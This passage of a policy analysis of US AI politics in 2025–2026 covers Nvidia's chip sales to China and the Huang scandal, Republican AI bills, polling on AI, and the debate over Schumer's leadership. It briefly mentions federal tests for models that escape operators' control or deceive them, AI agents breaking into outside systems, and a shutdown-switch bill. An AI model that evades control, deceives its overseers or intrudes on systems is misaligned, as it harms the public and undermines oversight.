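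There is little evidence that rival companies drove the campaign against Anthropic. OpenAI gained military work from the Pentagon dispute, but nothing shows that OpenAI caused it. Amazon's complaint came from a competitor, but Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and stood to lose money if the government took Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the personal hostility that followed, explain more of the campaign than competition does.

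The administration therefore used the strongest power on the ladder against one developer while declining to write rules for all of them. Hendrix and Lennett quote the scholar Alondra Nelson, who describes the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement". Officials can defend this as flexibility, since they stopped a model they considered dangerous without slowing other developers. But when companies are subject to officials' discretion instead of published rules, they have to keep those officials friendly, which makes dinners, donations and well-connected directors more valuable. That discretion also gives every developer a reason to sign whatever the president puts in front of it, as Amodei did less than four months after Lutnick's letter.

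## Nvidia and the limits on selling chips to China

Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips that frontier developers use to train their models. Its main dispute in Washington is over selling chips to China, and the sides differ from those in the fights over state laws and model reviews. Members of both parties in Congress want to restrict these sales, while Trump has mostly supported the company.

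The Commerce Department requires a license to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Biden administration tightened these export controls because it feared that the chips would strengthen China's military and shrink the American lead in AI. Existing law lets the department allow or block the sales without consulting Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A president can therefore loosen the controls without congressional approval.

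### Huang's calls to the president

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first met Trump in January 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, Trump was soon calling him at night to consult him on major decisions, and often overruled officials who had concerns about Huang. Nvidia agreed to invest $500 billion in the United States and committed $25 million to the new White House ballroom.

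Late in 2025 Huang also told Trump's advisers in the Oval Office that the president had to stop a patchwork of state AI laws, and Trump signed his executive order against those laws soon afterwards. David Sacks was at the meeting and wanted much the same thing, so Huang may only have sped up the order.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spent months planning limits on China's access to chips, and thought Trump agreed with them. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang then called Trump and recommended selling China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The White House told officials to scrap their plans. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue.

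That account comes from unnamed officials, and those who lost the argument had a reason to blame Huang. Trump also wanted good relations with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick already saw merit in Huang's position. Even so, this change was much bigger than the one technology leaders' calls produced in Trump's June 2026 order.

At about the same time, Nvidia defeated a bill in Congress. Indiana Republican Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That would be more than twice the $2.15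 million of federal lobbying Nvidia reported for the third quarter of 2026.

### Nearly 880,000 licensed chips

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. An applicant had to show that its exports would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

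The department then shared its proposed license conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly other Chinese buyers for comments. They suggested edits, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, presented their views on a call with US agencies. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports this from a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony. The department replied that agencies have long discussed conditions with license applicants. That is true, but the applicant here was Nvidia, and the conditions were meant to protect the United States from misuse by the buyers. It is not clear whether the department accepted any of the buyers' edits.

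By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The public learned this in November, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which account for 31% of the total, are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after the department had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so officials did not always ignore a Pentagon warning.

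None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them. The licenses are good evidence of what the administration was willing to allow, but China gained far less computing power from them than the administration approved.

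### Megaspeed and the rented chips

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips by buying smuggled ones or by renting time on chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia. The export rules mostly did not cover such rentals until November 2026.

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. US officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some to China, which it denies. According to a New York Times report summarized by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then passed it to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. According to the summary of Teter's testimony, the head of export controls had given him permission to speak to the investigators, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information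 about an open case.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. Huang testified that it stopped in June, but the committee's summary of Teter's account gives the date as October. Teter also said he may not have told Nvidia's other customers in Southeast Asia about this, so some of them may have kept supplying Megaspeed.

The case became a national scandal because Huang had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and intelligence officials have not definitively proved it. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and on November 17 Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

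Reports differ on why Trump intervened. The Standard's *Trump intervened in Nvidia reinstatement* cites people who said Trump and Vance thought only Huang could protect American open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mint says Trump acted after Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value and dragged down other stocks. Huang told senators he did not believe Trump wanted anything in return, but he got his job back with Trump's help and has an obvious reason to keep him happy.

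The administration did tighten some controls that month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule effective November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to China-based companies. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. On November 23, the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist.

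### The defense bill

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to write limits into law, so that neither Trump nor a later president could simply lift them. Negotiators took up three bills for the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act.

| Bill | What it would do | Where the details changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for a period, and limit Chinese companies' remote access to them | As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days to block a license |
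| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad | A tracking device or an inventory check could satisfy it |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines for China, then impose controls if talks fail | Companies would need US permission to service restricted machines; an earlier text banned servicing |

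A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department directly license rentals of computing power. The House has passed it separately.

Eastland reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had approved adding the three bills to the final defense package, and that Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed the day before. Negotiators expected to release the text within days. The bills are close to becoming law, but Congress had not voted on the package as of December 5. The White House has signaled support for some of the bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending and money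 for the Iran war.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict Nvidia less than the politics around it suggest. It would ban chips at the level of Blackwell, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have, so its main effect would be to stop him from changing his mind. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version as a permanent ban, but Eastland's later report says it would last at least 18 months. Neither account says the bill would ban the H200, the chip Huang persuaded Trump to release. ArcaMax reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, supported the bill in January, although he would have preferred it to ban the H200 too.

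The power to block licenses, if it survives from the original bill, is also weak. Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president could veto the resolution, and probably would, because his own administration would have just approved the license.

### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

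Huang argues that American companies should compete for Chinese customers because leaving the market would help Huawei, the Chinese technology company that makes rival chips. He says that without foreign competition at home, Huawei could improve its products and then sell them abroad. IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake* reports that he compared this to House members with 5G, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead in telecommunications equipment. He accepts that national security should limit what Nvidia sells. The administration has added that the H200 is well behind the latest chips.

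This argument does not depend on Huang's honesty, so the scandal did not refute it. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls it the strongest argument that supporters of tighter controls still have to answer.

Their first answer is that the same chips can serve the Chinese military, whatever the buyer says it will use them for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The House Select Committee on China (2026) raised a concern about supply in January, arguing that the H200 uses a scarce kind of memory that Nvidia also needs for its Blackwell chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.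 Filling those orders would have used memory that American customers wanted, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's principle that Americans should get the best chips first.

Which side is right depends mostly on how soon China could replace Nvidia's chips with its own. If Huawei can make enough good chips within a few years, refusing to sell loses Nvidia customers and gains the United States little time. If it can't, each chip Nvidia sells to China adds computing power the country could not otherwise have. Mast thinks China will be unable to make advanced chips for years without foreign machines, so the MATCH Act matters to his case. He and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said after a classified briefing in April that the controls had strengthened the American lead, but outsiders cannot check the evidence they saw.

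The smuggling and the overseas rentals support Mast's position, since Chinese companies would have less reason to go to such trouble if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. They also weaken Huang's point about dependence. Selling chips gives Washington leverage only if it might stop selling them, and a Chinese government that sees that risk has a strong reason to back Huawei even while sales continue.

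### Why the parties agreed

Mast does not generally favor regulating business. In a speech that The Ripon Society (2026) published, he said he did not think Congress had "any business telling our chip companies where to sell their products", but he made an exception because the chips have military uses. Elizabeth Warren also distinguished regulating the industry from keeping its technology from China's military. At the Senate hearing with Huang on December 3, she said she would fight the following year to rein in AI development, but that she had never met an American of either party who wanted China's military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

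The agreement predates the scandal. Mast introduced the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), even though Sacks opposed it. The committee approved the other two bills that spring, and by July *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add all three to the defense bill.

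But a security argument alone was not enough. Banks made one in 2025 and lost, and most Republicans stayed quiet when Trump approved the H200 sales. The defense bill the House passed in 2026 had no comparable limits on chips. Eastland notes that the White House usually lobbies for changes when the House and Senate reconcile their versions, and the three bills survived that stage in December.

By then Huang had admitted under oath that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Republicans had lost both chambers, and Nvidia had said it might accept some limits. Republican leaders also had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over. One case isn't enough to separate these causes, but the bills had broad support before November, and the White House showed no sign of accepting them until after it. The scandal probably weakened Nvidia's defenders more than it changed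 minds about China.

Issues other than security have also united the parties. Concern for children and musicians helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. But that defeat kept existing laws in place, while the chip bills would create new restrictions. The chip bills also fit more naturally in a defense bill than a consumer protection measure would.

### From chips to models

A vote to restrict Nvidia's sales is weak evidence of how a member would vote on rules for frontier developers. The chip limits do not hurt American developers, which compete with Chinese companies for chips and users, and may help them. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that the United States must not lose the AI race. A senator who believes that can vote to keep chips from China and also vote against safety audits at home, on the grounds that they would slow American companies.

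The November rule on data centers shows that the government can restrict chip exports without constraining AI developers. It extended the controls on chips but formally repealed Biden's wider export rule, including its control on the weights of the most advanced models. The administration had already said it would not enforce that rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. The defense bill's tracking requirement would apply to chips that leave the country, so it would not help officials monitor what developers train in American data centers.

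Nvidia has also urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. It invests in companies that release such models and agreed in August to buy Hugging Face. Trump and Vance's reported reason for wanting Huang back suggests that he may keep his influence on model rules even if he loses the dispute over exports.

The two debates could still merge if more members of Congress come to see the models themselves as a security threat. Bessent has already pushed for stricter policy on both, and the Commerce Department used its export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

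The chip fight is more directly useful as evidence about enforcement, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would rely on the commerce secretary to halt a dangerous model. Lutnick's Commerce Department took Chinese buyers' comments on its license conditions and let Nvidia's lawyer approach its investigators. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia shares linked to his family affected his decisions, though nobody has shown that they did. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). His answers should help senators decide how much discretion to give a commerce secretary over frontier models.

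## Republicans in Congress who want to restrict AI companies

Many Republicans in Congress want to keep American chips out of China, but far fewer want to regulate the American companies that train models on those chips. Trump and the party's congressional leaders have mostly opposed such regulation. A smaller group, led in the Senate by Josh Hawley of Missouri, wants the government to test frontier models and fine developers that refuse testing. By October 2026, Politico was describing a schism in the party over Hawley's "populist push", according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

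### Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman who gave up on the state moratorium in July 2025, published a broader AI framework that September. One of its five parts covered free speech, and its first bill was the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product without following some of the usual rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* notes that Utah opened one for all industries in 2021, and that more than 50 countries have used them for financial technology.

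Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a company would apply to the White House science office for waivers of specific federal rules. It would have to list the foreseeable risks to health, property and fair trade, and explain how it would reduce them. The office would send the application to whichever agency enforces the rule, and the agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed the deadline, the office could presume it had no objection. The office's director could also propose waivers without a company's request and grant one on appeal after an agency refused. Each waiver would last two years, and a company could keep one for up to ten, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

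The presumption about missed deadlines is the most worrying part, because an understaffed agency could lose control of its own rule. The bill also defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which would probably leave out someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system.

The SANDBOX Act would only remove duties from AI companies, so it does not count as a constraint on them. It would change little about how developers train frontier models, because there are no federal safety rules for that training to waive. Developers would gain more when selling AI products in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and finance.

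Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, supported Cruz's effort at a hearing, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS* collected endorsements from technology companies and academics. Despite this support, Cruz's bill had seen no action as of May 2026 since its referral to the committee he chairs, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2750*.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

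Less than three weeks after Cruz introduced his bill, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced one that would do nearly the opposite. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses. Their developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing program and give the department whatever it requested, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered model, even for free, without meeting these requirements. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

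The department would run classified tests for dangers such as a model escaping its operators' control, deceiving them, or helping a foreign enemy build weapons. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight with licensing requirements. It would also have to propose ways of managing artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arrive, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

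The bill would ban developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing, but the model would not have to pass, so a company could still release one that did very badly. That puts the bill on the third rung of the ladder, mandatory independent evaluation, with the government as the evaluator. The department might be able to delay a release by asking for more material, but it would have no explicit power to halt a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary that power. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has no preemption clause, so state laws would stay in force.

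The bill went to Cruz's committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no further action as of June 2026. In September, after AI agents broke into outside systems and several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees warned of existential risks, the two sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before its six-week election recess and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

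The views of the committee chairman, the speaker and the president are enough to explain why the bill stalled. The chairman had tried to freeze state AI laws a few months earlier, and the other two agreed with him. Company lobbying may have reinforced those views, but there is no public sign that any of the three dropped earlier support for mandatory testing.

### Other Republican bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn seems to have adopted Hawley and Blumenthal's program. Her office published a draft bill with sections titled "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties" and "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the same headings their bill uses. The draft also includes her online safety rules for children and the GUARD Act, which would stop minors from using AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. This is a considerable change from 2025, when she briefly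 accepted a five-year freeze that would have covered state laws on frontier AI.

| Measure | Republican sponsor | What it would do | Place on the ladder | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Cruz | Waive federal rules for AI products | None, since it removes duties | In committee as of May 2026 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Make developers join federal testing | Mandatory independent evaluation | In committee as of June 2026; sponsors sought a vote in September |
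| Blackburn's draft | Blackburn | Combine an evaluation program with child safety rules | Apparently the same | Draft |
| Liability bill | Hawley | Impose new liability on AI developers and operators | Legal liability | Introduced |
| "Kill switch" bill | Nathaniel Moran of Texas, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat | Make companies build in a shutdown switch that a person controls | A design duty, below a government power to halt a model | Proposed |
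| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte | Require outside audits and let the commerce secretary halt a model | Power to halt a model | Introduced in July 2026 |
| GRID Act | Hawley | Make data centers supply their own power and disclose their use of utilities | Outside it | Introduced in February 2026 |

MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describes Hawley's liability bill, and Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the GRID Act.

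Republicans have sponsored or co-sponsored AI bills at nearly every level of strictness. Most of the stricter bills have a Democratic co-sponsor, which will make them easier to revive in a Democratic Congress.

### Why many Republicans prefer restraint

Cruz's argument about China concerns values as well as power. He told MeriTalk's readers that if the United States fell behind, AI would carry "the values of regimes that use AI to control rather than to liberate". That concern extends to American officials, because a language model mostly produces text, and an official who can decide which answers are unsafe may also be able to decide which opinions are unsafe. Many conservatives believe that federal officials pressed social media companies to suppress lawful posts during the pandemic, and they expect the same to happen with AI.

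The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives them some reason to worry. Its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which a future administration could stretch to cover almost any complaint. The department could only report such an incident, not punish it. But a department that can demand a company's code and weights can put a lot of informal pressure on that company. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the best recent evidence for this fear, although the officials involved were Republicans.

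The bill is also easier than California's law to criticize for protecting large companies, because it has no revenue threshold and covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the computing limit. A start-up that adapted a large open-weight model could face the same minimum fine as Google. Sponsors could fix this by adding a revenue threshold, so it is a much better reason to amend the bill than to reject it.

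Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican in the House, told MeriTalk that defenders need advanced AI tools to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This is a practical reason for caution about restrictions, since a rule that delayed a strong model would also delay its use in defense. But testing is needed to learn whether a model is more useful to defenders or attackers, and Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave defenders access first without a general release.

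### The conservative case for binding rules

Conservatives who want AI rules usually want to protect families, workers and the country. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, told Weigel (2025) that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers, and the pro-family and child-safety movements. Weigel's article, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, also describes Republicans who worry that chatbots will take jobs, deepen male loneliness and hasten the decline of reading. Steve Bannon, who helped turn Blackburn against the moratorium compromise, makes a similar populist argument.

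Their best argument for restricting frontier models is national security. If a model can break into critical infrastructure without being told to, a private company should not be the only judge of whether to release it. Republicans accept federal control over other dangerous technologies, and the department Hawley chose already oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Liability also suits conservatives who distrust agencies, because companies would pay for the harm they caused without needing an official to approve their products in advance.

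Toscano blamed Trump's unpopular policy on an adviser "whose interests are fundamentally misaligned with the base", meaning David Sacks. That explanation now looks weaker, because the White House still preferred self-policing after Sacks left.

Republican governors have resisted their party's leaders mainly over whether states can regulate AI. In June 2025, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene made the same case that November, writing that states "must retain the right to regulate". Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* describes Ron DeSantis of Florida as the most notable Republican to have distanced himself from Trump's position. Republican governors have helped preserve the states' right to constrain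 developers, but Democratic governors signed all three of the frontier safety laws that states have enacted.

### The argument after the election

The Alliance for a Better Future, an advocacy group, addressed the Republican Party's AI problem in a memo on November 6, three days after the election. It cited polling by Navigator Research, a progressive project, which found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress had tripled. The polling also found that Democrats had a nine-point lead on which party people trust to handle AI.

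Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of respondents naming AI as a top issue rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in early October 2026, compared with 61% for inflation, 44% for jobs and the economy, and 41% for health care. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. In that survey, 34% of people supporting Republican candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 54% of those supporting Democrats.

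The numbers on trust differ a good deal between polls.

| Poll | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 2025 | 23% | 25% | About 52% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | About 18% |
| Navigator, October 1–5, 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The December figures come from *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), and the October figures come from *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026). *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the Siena result. The two-point Republican lead was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led.

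Some of the gap between the September and October polls may be a real change, since Trump hosted AI executives and praised self-policing between the two. The wording probably matters too, because Navigator seems to have let people choose neither party and set Democrats against "Trump and Republicans". In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, yet few thought either party had an advantage on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Trump's position may therefore be hurting Republicans more than voters' beliefs about the party are. Either side could still win over many of the 44% who chose neither party or were unsure on AI, compared with only 20% on immigration.

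Republican voters give Hawley mixed support. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found that 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in June, down from 59% in 2023. Concern fell most among conservatives, who matter most in primaries. Democratic concern rose from 46% to 56% over the same period. Navigator also found that Republicans' opinion of AI improved sharply between September and October, just after Trump's meeting with the executives.

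Even so, 61% of Republicans told Navigator they wanted more regulation of AI, a higher share than among independents. But "more regulation" could mean anything from protecting children to requiring outside audits, so the result is weak evidence of support for Hawley's testing program. When Navigator asked whom people trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts and 33% picked a new federal agency, which suggests that outside audits would be easier to win support for than a new regulator.

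Opposition to data centers is clearer. By 44% to 14%, Pew's Republican voters disliked leaders who support building them nearby. On November 11 Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority, and he called for a national moratorium on data centers, an idea that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already put into a House bill. Politico described him as the "highest-ranking Republican" to support one, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*

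A moratorium on new data centers could hurt frontier developers more than any audit, because it would limit the computing power they can add in the United States. But it would be a poor safety measure, since it would treat careful and reckless companies alike, require no model testing, and leave existing data centers running. Hawley has a political advantage in that Republican voters already want something like it.

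Trump disagreed with the whole argument. After the election he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and that only foolish leaders would turn down the riches data centers bring. Cruz moved a little toward Hawley. He said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, although he opposed creating a separate AI committee. The remark is notable because Cruz wrote the SANDBOX Act, but he did not say which duties he would accept.

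### What would let Hawley's side win

The obstacle that has changed most is control of the committees. From January a Democrat will chair the Commerce Committee and can hold the hearing on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill that Cruz did not. Hawley will lose the chair of his Judiciary subcommittee, which he has used for hearings on chatbots, so he will depend on Democrats to take up his proposals. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) predicts that the new chairs will start with hearings, document requests and subpoenas, which need no Republican votes.

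Democrats could also force Republicans to vote on a safety bill, a vote the current leaders have avoided. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and only Hawley looks certain to support mandatory testing. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW in September that they take AI's risks seriously, but that is a much weaker commitment than voting for fines of $1 million a day. Cruz might bring more votes than anyone else, but in return he would probably demand preemption, which Hawley fought in 2025 and many Democrats oppose.

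Democrats have their own reason to hesitate, since they gain less from a law that carries a Republican's name if they expect to win votes from the contrast with Trump. Karthik Ganapathy, who co-founded a Democratic group that campaigns on AI, told Riccardi that on this issue he would "rather be us than them". Solender notes that big bipartisan laws have tended to follow crises, and another serious AI incident could change both parties' calculations.

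Trump's signature is harder to get, and that had not changed by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicted that Democrats would get some Republican help but still struggle, partly because Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry. Democrats are unlikely to find enough Republicans to override a veto. As with the chip bills, they could instead attach a testing requirement to the next defense bill, due in late 2027, and rely on Trump's wish to sign it. That worked for chips only after a spy scandal and with Republican committee chairs' support.

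The 2028 presidential nomination could matter more than any of this, because the next president could sign bills that Trump would not. The contest had barely begun by December 2026. Riccardi reports that many people expect DeSantis to run, but he leaves the governorship in January and will then have no office from which to make AI policy. Vice President Vance, another likely candidate, has mostly sided with the industry. Pew's figures suggest that a candidate who broke with Trump on AI would win over Republican primary voters more easily on data centers than on frontier models.

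## Senate Democrats' vote on Schumer and the case for new leaders

In January 2027 Democrats take over the committees and the Senate floor, where Republican leaders had let Hawley's testing bill stall. Some progressive activists expect this to change little, because they think Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries are too close to the technology industry to regulate it. They wanted Senate Democrats to replace Schumer before the new Congress began, but the senators voted on December 1, 2026, to keep him.

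### The argument for new leaders

Heer (2025) made the case most directly in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, an article for The Nation. He argued that voters want the government to regulate AI and that Republicans under Trump have adopted Silicon Valley's agenda. Democrats, he wrote, are split between economic populists who would restrain the industry and "pro-corporate party leaders" who would serve it. He concluded that the party could not win on AI until it replaced those leaders.

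In September 2026, Henry Burke of the Revolving Door Project wrote that Jessica Schumer's new job at OpenAI threatened the Democrats' anti-corruption message. The Working Families Party, which is influential in New York politics, opposed Chuck Schumer's bid to remain leader. After the vote, its federal affairs director, Amirah Sequeira, told Common Dreams that Senate Democrats could not afford to "bend a knee to the corporate lobbyists and CEOs" who benefit from inaction.

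Those calling for new leaders argue that Schumer has let technology bills die, that his party courts the industry's donors, that his daughters work for technology companies, and that a majority leader can keep any bill from getting a vote. If all of that is true, a Democratic majority under Schumer would not be enough to constrain AI developers.

One reading of Heer's prediction has already failed. Democrats gained nine Senate seats under Schumer, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026), and by October Navigator's polling showed that more people trusted Democrats than Republicans on AI. But Heer may have meant winning the fight over the rules, which we can't judge until at least 2027.

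### Schumer's record

The critics' best evidence is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the 2022 antitrust bill that would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Democrats held the House, the Senate and the presidency that year, and the bill had Republican sponsors. But Schumer said it lacked 60 votes and never brought it to a floor vote.

In August 2025 Demand Progress (2025) and other advocacy groups told Schumer that "the days of deferring to Big Tech talking points" were over. They cited the 99–1 defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws as proof that senators would stand up to the companies. But that vote only preserved existing state laws, and imposing new duties is much harder.

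Schumer has also brought bills to the floor that big technology companies opposed. In July 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety package 91–3 over the objections of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Amazon. The Republican House never voted on it.

Schumer began his work on AI with a strong public commitment, asking in June 2023, "If the government doesn't step in, who will fill its place?" (Fortune, 2023). By September he wanted Congress to pass bipartisan legislation within a year, according to the Associated Press article *Tech titans give senators advice on AI in a closed-door forum*. He then held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the press and public, where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and others.

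Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that this secrecy helped kill the legislation because it gave executives extraordinary access and left the public with little understanding of the proposals. They had objected to the format when Schumer announced it in 2023. They are right that the format left no full public record of what the companies asked for. But other Senate committees held public hearings on AI that year, including one in May where Sam Altman testified, so secrecy is unlikely to be the main reason Congress did nothing.

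The forums led to a 33-page roadmap in May 2024, which Schumer wrote with another Democrat and two Republicans. It recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), though an Associated Press story carried by WFTV spreads the sum over three years. The senators told Fortune (2024) that regulation was also urgently needed, but the roadmap made only broad recommendations and imposed no requirements on developers. Hickok and Rotenberg criticize it for including little about safeguards. When Republicans won the Senate that November, Transformer reported that Schumer's framework was "dead".

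Schumer said publicly that he wanted a law within a year, met the companies in private, and ended up with a spending plan. Industry influence would produce this outcome, but so could negotiating with two Republicans while their party held the House. Schumer blames Senate Republicans for walking away from talks on bipartisan bills. Early drafts of the roadmap would help settle whether industry influence was responsible by showing whether the four senators removed stronger provisions and who asked them to.

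### Donors and daughters

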